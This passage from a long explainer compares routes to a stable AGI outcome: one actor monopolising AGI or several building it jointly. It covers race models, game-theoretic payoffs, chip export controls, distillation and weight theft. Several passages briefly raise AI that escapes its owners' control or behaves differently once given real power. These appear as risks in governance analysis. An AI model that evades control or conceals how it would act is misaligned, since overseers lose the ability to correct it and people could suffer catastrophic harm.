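# Two routes to a stable outcome for AGI: allowing only one actor to build it, or building it jointly

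## What is a stable AI endpoint, and what are the two routes to it?

In writing on AI governance, a stable endpoint is a situation in which AI no longer threatens catastrophe and no actor has both the means and the motive to upset the arrangement. The idea matters most to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual or economic work that people can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others are trying to build it. Some writers think a world with many rival builders will not stay safe, and that lasting stability requires a single project. The two main routes to a single project are for one actor to build AGI and stop everyone else from doing so, or for several parties to build it together.

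### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define AGI as systems about as capable as humans across the vast majority of intellectual tasks, such as a drop-in replacement for any remote worker. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the benchmark and scores systems from 0% to 100% based on human cognitive tests. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sets a much higher bar, requiring AGI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg prefers a scale that runs from "minimal AGI",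 which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, through "full AGI", which can also produce new scientific theories, to superintelligence.

How AGI is defined affects any attempt to restrict who builds it. Helen Toner (2026), who works on AI policy, points out that AI abilities are uneven, so a system may meet one definition long before it meets another. Toner thinks today's best systems already meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. If the definition is easy to meet, a monopoly may no longer be possible, because several companies have already met it. A monopoly is still possible under a definition as demanding as Forethought's, but someone has to decide when AGI has arrived. The draft treaty in the same note gives that job, if necessary, to an expert committee.

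Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. One path to it is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement by doing AI research. Barnett and Scher single out a version in which only the software improves, which could happen on existing chips. A large enough explosion could give the first builder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate every rival. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that such a builder might, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and block other superintelligence projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. Forethought calls this speculative, and nobody yet knows how fast an intelligence explosion would be or how concentrated it would be in one project.

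Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes in it the chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Compute is bulky and expensive, but weights are a file that can be copied, so a thief who steals an AGI's weights gets the model without paying for the compute to train it.

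*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as making or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values". Bengio and colleagues note that whose intentions count depends on the context, and can range from those of developers and users to those of society as a whole. Forethought expects that if a single project builds the only AGI, its governing board will have the final say. Perfect alignment would then remove the danger of the system pursuing its own goals, but the board could still use it to pursue any goals it liked.

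### What makes an endpoint stable

Katzke and Bullock, in Convergence Analysis's *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), argue that AI governance should aim at "existential security", a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. They call such a state an endgame. A theory of victory, a term they borrow from warfare, combines an endgame with a plausible strategy for reaching it.

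Katzke and Bullock insist on "negligible" risk because even small risks add up. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and the chance of getting through five centuries is below 1%. They ask for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. At a constant yearly risk *p*, the expected time is 1/*p*, so a thousand years corresponds to a risk of 0.1% a year. That still leaves a chance of almost 10% of catastrophe in the first hundred years, which seems too high to call negligible. But the argument assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If it shrinks fast enough from year to year, the total risk stays bounded, and a settlement that begins with some danger can still turn out secure.

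Low risk today is only half of stability, since an arrangement that works can still have enemies. So a stable endpoint has to pass two tests:

- The risk of catastrophe stays low.
- No capable actor has both the means and the motive to break the arrangement.

Nuclear history shows how an arrangement can fail either one. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, so a nuclear exchange was impossible. But the Soviet Union had a strong motive to end the monopoly, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. Mutually assured destruction followed, in which each side holds back because the other would retaliate. This has lasted for decades, but Katzke and Bullock deny that it provides existential security, because it works only to the extent that nuclear powers act rationally.

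With AGI, the means include chips, model weights, expertise and the military force to attack someone else's data centres. Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to develop dangerous AI, probably in violation of an agreement. A long breakout time gives others a chance to react. Motives range from the hope of getting ahead to the fear of being at a rival's mercy.

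The two tests don't guarantee a good endpoint, since an efficient world dictatorship might pass both. For this reason, Katzke and Bullock also require an endgame to keep humanity's options open, and Barnett and Scher count a stable global authoritarian regime among the catastrophes to avoid.

### Three endgames

Katzke and Bullock describe three endgames and do not choose between them. The simplest is a moratorium, in which states agree to halt AI development beyond a set level and enforce the halt indefinitely, chiefly by controlling compute. Humanity could still lift the ban once it has robust safeguards. The ban would be hard to maintain because a state that fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage has a reason to cheat, and because advanced AI promises medical and economic benefits that nuclear weapons never did.

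Defensive acceleration, a term from the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, leaves more room for many actors to build AGI. Under this approach, governments and technologists would steer research so that defensive uses of AI, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, keep ahead of offensive ones. Katzke and Bullock doubt that profit-seeking companies would do this on their own, and note that it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will favour attack or defence. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

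The remaining endgame is the "AI Leviathan", named after the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. It is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to enforce existential security. In effect, its operators use AGI to keep a monopoly on AGI. This deals with the enforcement problem of a moratorium, because an actor without AGI presumably could not resist. But it requires someone to build AGI first and keep it under control.

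Katzke and Bullock propose that a Leviathan is not worth it if the first AGI is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. This compares the wrong quantities. Suppose the first AGI has a 30% chance of going wrong and a moratorium has a 20% chance of success. Under this rule, the Leviathan should be rejected, although it would work in 70% of cases and the moratorium in 20%. If both failures are equally bad, the chance that the first AGI goes wrong should be compared with the chance that the moratorium fails. But the failures may not be equally bad, because people can try again after a moratorium breaks down and may not be able to after losing control of an AGI.

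A Leviathan can come about in two ways. The first actor to reach AGI might impose it, by force or by what Katzke and Bullock call "superintelligent diplomacy", or several actors might create it by agreement, to escape the dangers of a world with many AGI powers. The same choice arose over the atomic bomb in 1945. Shortly after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, and suggested that the United States use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament outside its own alliance. He wrote that if this took one or two wars, they would be brief. Albert Einstein also wanted central authority over the bomb, but he rejected preventive war and called for a federal world government that the Soviet bloc could join at once or later.

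### The two routes

On the single-actor route, one company, state or bloc builds AGI and prevents all others from doing so. On the joint route, several parties jointly build and govern one AGI system and give up their separate projects. A state that reaches AGI first but then lets its rivals catch up has not taken the single-actor route, and governments that sign common safety rules while each keeps its own laboratory have not taken the joint route. In a coalition project, which combines the two routes, some states build AGI jointly and prevent non-members from building it.

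The single-actor route works mainly by denying outsiders the means to build AGI, namely the chips, the weights and the know-how, whether or not they resent the monopoly. The joint route works mainly by reducing the motive, since a party with a share in the only AGI has less reason to build another. Each route still has to address both means and motive, because an excluded nuclear power has the means to attack, and a partner in a joint project may learn enough to build AGI alone.

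### How many projects, and how many controllers?

People arguing about "centralising" AGI often conflate two questions: how many projects exist, and how many parties control them. A party counts as a controller if it has a real share in decisions about what the system will value, who may use it and when training stops. The number of projects mostly affects racing, where rivals cut corners for fear of losing, while the number of controllers mostly affects the risk of abuse of power. Forethought attributes most of the gains from an international project to a monopoly on AGI development and, separately, to curbs on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

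| Case | Projects | Controllers | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | One | One company, while its government stays out | Single-actor |
| One state | One | One government | Single-actor |
| Allied coalition | One, with non-members barred | Several friendly governments | Both combined |
| US–China project | One | Rival governments | Joint |
| Today's competing companies | Several | Several, each in charge of its own project | Neither |

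The one-company case probably would not last. A government has far more hard power than any company on its territory and can watch what the company does, so Forethought expects it to step in once the company becomes extremely powerful, which leads to the one-state case. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a version in which the US government centralises AGI development in one project under its direct control, and cites a 2024 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that merging the western efforts might prompt China to speed up and centralise too, which would leave two projects in a race. The United States would also have to stop China from building AGI to belong in the one-state row.

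For the allied coalition, the number of controllers depends on the voting rules. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) outlines "Intelsat for AGI", a project named after the international organisation that developed the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone, but major decisions would also need the consent of most founding members. The project would therefore have one controller for most decisions and several for major ones, such as whether to release the weights.

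A joint US–China project would include the main rivals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", modeled on the European particle-physics laboratory, in which adversaries could build trust by increasing their investments step by step.

The two counts are not entirely independent. Forethought points out that mergers between projects also remove competitors with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, so fewer projects can mean weaker checks on whoever is in control. Projects may also become difficult to count. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) raises the possibility that AGI emerges as a patchwork of many agents that together achieve what none could alone. No single project would then have built AGI, and a ban on rival projects would have no obvious target.

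### Alternatives to both routes

Three other arrangements would not require a single AGI project, at least for a time. One is a lasting moratorium. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research until development can proceed safely. This postpones the question of who builds AGI. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, but they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks and mention a single collaborative project as one possible next step. The second is a balance among many AGI powers, each too well defended for the others to overpower, which is roughly where defensive acceleration leads. The balance would have to survive every later advance in AI, including an intelligence explosion in one country before the others. The third is deterrence by sabotage, in which great powers hold AI below a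 dangerous level by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in a simple game between the United States and China, even though mutual cooperation would bring both more growth.

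## Why would one AGI project be safer than several?

Both routes assume that a single AGI project is less likely to end in catastrophe than several competing ones. The main argument is that a team without rivals has less reason to cut corners. The argument's strength depends on how far apart the rivals are, how much they mind losing and what they can see of each other's work.

### A model of the race

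*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, with probability *s* that its AI works as intended and 1 − *s* that it causes a disaster.

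A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*. When *µ* is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

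Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone, for three levels of knowledge. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
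| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in every row of the table. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk at higher values of *µ*, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

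Knowing more about rivals' capabilities also tends to raise the risk, because a team that sees a close rival behind it has a reason to cut corners. But the teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other. When teams can react, seeing that a rival has stopped can end a race. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance a technology until they decide to stop permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the firms find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

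### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − *D*. Just under that level the second team would win, and its AI would work with probability *s* − *D*, so that is its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it receives 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking does not pay as long as

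*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while staying ahead, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*). Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for any number of teams, where *D* is the lead over the second-place team.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 with the same lead. At full enmity, the leader would need a lead of 0.5 to be equally safe.

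The single-actor route is meant to raise *D*, and the joint route is meant to lower *e*. Armstrong and colleagues list merging into joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity.

But each route can also worsen the other number. If a chip embargo doubles the lead from 0.2 to 0.4, and resentment of the embargo doubles enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader is no safer than before. A joint project spreads know-how among its members, so if it collapses, they may be nearly level in capability. With a lead of 0.05 and enmity still at 0.4, safety drops to 0.125.

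Leads are also hard to keep. An article in Lawfare argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because AI knowledge leaks so readily through copying, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and reverse engineering.

### Would a project without rivals be careful?

In this model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety (*s* = 1) and never cause a disaster. This follows from the assumption that total safety is always possible and only slows the team down. A real team might not know how to make AGI safe, however long it took, or might want AGI enough to accept considerable danger.

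*Racing to Ruin* illustrates how much a monopoly might help. In one example, a firm's profit depends on its own technology and its market share, and the danger grows as the technology advances. With one set of Fudenberg and Koh's values, a firm whose rival makes no progress stops after about 1.9 units of progress, while two evenly matched firms can go on to about 3.5. The chance of disaster is roughly 44% for the lone firm and 78% for the pair. The values are only illustrative, but the lone firm still runs a large risk because it weighs the danger against its own profits and ignores what everyone else would lose.

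Other economists also find that competition can be dangerous, with qualifications. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Consolidation improves welfare in some cases, but not in all. Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself. In their model, a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

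### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Rivals might not need to merge if each would slow down whenever it expected the others to, and a joint project would also be easier to hold together. They would behave this way in a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would keep racing because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody raced.

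Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They grant supporters of racing their assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival, but argue that these assumptions make racing very dangerous even for the winner. Rivals would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower could also destroy its owner if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

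Their example gives each state the following payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

(The published table matches the paper's argument only if the column player's payoff comes first in the two mixed cells, and the table above follows the argument.)

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected payoff from holding back is 10*p*, and the expected payoff from racing is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* only has to exceed 1/9, or about 11%. If the payoff from racing against a rival that holds back were 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better at every value of *p*.

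The 11% figure is so low because the table gives a state 0 for holding back while its rival races, barely less than the 1 it gets from a mutual race. Many supporters of racing would say that being at a rival's mercy is far worse than a mutual race. If it is worth −10, restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above 11/19, or about 58%. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a mutual race also threatens a state's survival, so its payoff should fall too. If both outcomes are equally terrible, a state has almost nothing to lose by holding back. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how much worse it is to hold back while a rival races than to race as well.

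Katzke and Futerman also show how a state could rationally risk human survival. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will choose to build. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10%.

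*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models when a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development, and exactly one of them gets AGI. The winner receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that develops at the normal pace against an accelerating rival wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. A country that accelerates when its rival does not gains *k* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expected winnings. If *k* is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *k* is smaller than *c*, the outcome is stable when both countries develop at the normal pace and also when both accelerate.

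With the same payoffs, a country does better by holding back when *p* is greater than *k*/*c*. If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, then *k* = 2. If the shared cost is 10, a country should hold back once it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to do the same. If the cost is 4, the threshold is 50%, and if the cost is 1, no amount of trust is enough. A sharing agreement that raises *B* towards *A* reduces *k*, so a country can hold back with less trust in its rival.

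Some AI company heads describe their position as a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, though, and a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by persuading its rivals to stop.

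### When would a state hold back out of self-interest?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two self-interested states would pause work on superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses has none. The choice depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap between the leader and the laggard.
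- The winner's advantage *W*, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (winner takes all).
- The cost *C* of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty *σ*, which Roussel and colleagues describe as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas one side always wins, and a higher *σ* means that chance plays a larger part in deciding which.

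For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Case | Pauses if the rival also pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* above 0.76 | *C* above 2.16 |
| *W* = 0.5, *σ* = 0.2 | At any *C* | *C* above 0.58 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 8.86 |

In the first case, both states race if *C* is below 0.76, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 0.76 and 2.16, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 2.16, both pause whatever each expects the other to do, which the paper calls Safe Harmony. Halving the winner's advantage removes Preemption.

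Suppose one state has a lead and would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.2. At *C* = 1 the leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. At *C* = 2 both pause, whereas two equal states would still need to trust each other. So a bigger lead helps only if the laggard is afraid enough of losing control, which is a problem for a single-actor strategy against a rival that isn't that afraid.

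In this model, the payoff from losing to a rival is never below 0, while the payoff from a catastrophe can be any negative number. On that scale, these thresholds look easy to meet, since human extinction would surely be more than two or three times as bad as a safe win is good. A government that thinks life under its rival would be nearly as bad as extinction would not accept that scale. A state that "pauses" can still win, so in the formulas a pause works like slow and perfectly safe development. The results therefore support a slowdown more clearly than a ban.

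In practice, governments act on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are decent evidence that alarm has grown, but not that it has grown faster than the perceived prize. That matters because a larger perceived *W* pushes the thresholds back up.

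*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that players may race however large the shared catastrophe would be. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway, and the disaster would hit everyone, a state cannot escape it by holding back, so the size of the disaster does not affect its choice. The same is true in the RAND game, where accelerating is the best reply to an accelerating rival at any value of *c*. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the danger depends on who wins, so a careful state makes the world safer just by having a chance of winning. Much therefore depends on whether one side's caution does any good when the other side is reckless.

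### The case for several projects

Rivals may also be able to slow down without merging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with safety research out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen. Faster safety research favours restraint, but does not by itself rule out a race. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a larger lead before anyone responds.

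The idea has some support in the industry. Fudenberg and Koh note that Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Defenders of a single project see the low-danger case as the weak point, because firms that underestimate the danger will race and may find out too late how large it was.

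Competition can also make AI safer. Besides exposing each other's malpractice, rivals have reasons to publish safety research to seem more responsible, as Forethought points out. They may also build safer products, if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. A single project would lose much of this benefit, and teams inside it could still race each other to some extent. Defenders of a single project can reply that customers are badly placed to judge the most important dangers. A buyer who notices that a chatbot gives poor answers still can't tell whether it would behave differently once it had real power.

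A mistake in the only project could also affect everyone, with no independent AGI to help contain it. Whether a second project would reduce the risk depends on whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each project independently has a 5% chance of failing. If any failure is catastrophic, two projects carry a 9.75% risk, and one project is clearly safer. If a working AGI can contain a failed one, both projects would have to fail, and the risk is only 0.25%. Armstrong and colleagues leave out containment because only the first AI matters in their model. But the 0.25% figure assumes that failures are independent, and projects that use similar methods are likely to make similar mistakes. Containment would also have to work against threats such as engineered pandemics, where Barnett and Scher expect attackers to have the advantage.

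The objection that weighs most with Forethought is that a single project concentrates power, with a greater risk of a coup or permanent dictatorship.

Finally, a merger of Western projects could spur China to centralise too. According to Forethought, pooling Western computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause at the critical moment. But China might centralise more efficiently, try harder to steal the model weights, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation might also slow a merged project. And if the merger were partly intended to beat China, American leaders would find it harder to pause even with a comfortable lead.

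This worry is stronger if China is not yet racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking a race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that racers try to slow their competitors as well as speed themselves up, and that a rival is likely to notice both. But Forethought accepts that China may not have enough computing power to respond, in which case a merger would lengthen the merged project's lead and reduce racing. Including China in the project would avoid the problem, but would require much more trust than a merger among allies.

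Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear. It leans this way partly because its authors think the chance of doom from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher, and that racing causes much of it, could accept all of Forethought's arguments about power and still prefer one project. Forethought also thinks regulation would probably restrain several Western companies, but admits that good regulation is hard in such a young field. It expects how well projects are run to matter more than whether there is one or several.

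## How could one actor keep every other from reaching AGI?

An actor that wants to be the only builder of AGI has to cut off everyone else's access to chips, know-how and model weights, first at home and then abroad. Barnett and Scher study an American version, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. The government would have to keep its lead, keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, avoid a great-power war, avoid building a misaligned system, prevent a power grab at home, and turn its lead into a decisive advantage. They rate the plan's risk of misuse as low and its risks of war, lock-in and loss of control as high.

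The United States is the natural test case because it has most of the world's AI compute and has tried since 2022 to limit China's.

### One developer at home

A government can license a single company to train models above a set level, or merge the leading companies into one project. Either way, its authority extends to the data centres on its soil, and those in the United States hold most of the world's capacity. Since 2022, 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

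The closest rivals of any leading American developer are other American developers, which debates about China tend to overlook. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top spot in October on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, with Google close behind.

Know-how leaks out of a domestic monopoly through people and publications. Engineers who dislike a merger can take what they know elsewhere, and a company can publish its model's weights, as Amazon did with Ergo on 1 December 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published and that users can remove its safeguards. A monopoly would therefore need a ban on open weights above some level. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026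 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### Chips and the machines that make them

Advanced chips are the easiest input to restrict because so few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only Nvidia is American, so the United States needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation, or a way to compel it. One way is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Washington has widened its controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

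The controls have helped to keep Chinese hardware well behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei's flagship chip for 2026 has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, so Nvidia will add roughly 25 times as much compute. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, because its manufacturer cannot buy the best lithography machines and Chinese substitutes will probably not arrive before then. Huawei hopes to compensate by linking thousands of chips into one system and, from 2030, by stacking circuits.

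A rival that is four years behind could still reach AGI. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s. A monopolist has to keep each rival below the amount of compute that AGI requires, and nobody knows what that amount is. Export controls don't remove the chips a country already owns, and smugglers add to that stock. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that states monitor shipments, keep inventories of chips and use chips that can report their location. These measures are meant mainly to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors, but they would also work against a rival state's smugglers.

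### Remote access to data centres

A company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make that year.

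BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

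The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Sites that share their workload count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

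Early reports suggest that the rule could slow Chinese AI developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who say that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, might have to postpone its GLM-5.5 model to the first quarter of 2027 or later. But these forecasts date from the rule's first week, and a company that hopes for licences has some reason to make the damage sound serious.

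The weakness is that an exporter may not know who is using its chips, because a customer can hide behind an intermediary. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba. A customer could also spread its work over several unconnected sites, each below the limit. That would suit running models better than training a large one, which needs fast links between chips.

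### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on a stronger one's answers, can cost much less than reaching the same level independently. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It reports increasingly sophisticated methods for training Chinese models on the output of American ones, and warns that this could undercut the chip controls. Distillation is not illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too.

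The companies that run the strongest models have more control over distillation than governments do. They can check who their customers are, limit how many queries each can make, look for suspicious patterns of use and withhold the model's intermediate reasoning. One of the insiders in The Business Times attributes part of GLM-5.5's delay to better safeguards of this kind. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as facing both the government's rule and the American labs' measures. But scarcity also pushes developers to make their models more efficient. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (individual weights), and says a new design lets it match models roughly three to four times as large.

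As long as anyone can buy access, some distillation will continue, because a customer collecting training data can ask the same questions as an ordinary customer. A monopolist could stop it by keeping its best model in-house. That would be expensive for today's companies, whose sales help pay for their chips, but a government project close to AGI might readily do it.

### Theft of weights and ideas

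Secrecy of that kind is only useful if nobody steals the model. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on a single drive. The developer has to protect every machine that holds a copy and every person with access to those machines. Hendrycks and colleagues say this problem has no purely technical solution, because the threat includes insiders and strict security slows down the work. A project with thorough security may therefore lose part of its lead.

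Chip controls still help somewhat if someone steals the model, because a thief with a tenth of the owner's compute can run only about a tenth as many copies. But those copies could still do AI research.

Algorithms are even harder to guard than weights, because an engineer can memorize the main idea of a new training method. A stolen method also stays useful longer than stolen weights, since the thief can use it to train the next model.

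American export law does little about either. The Biden administration created an export category for model weights in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing that category, and the November rule formally removed it.

### Watching foreign projects

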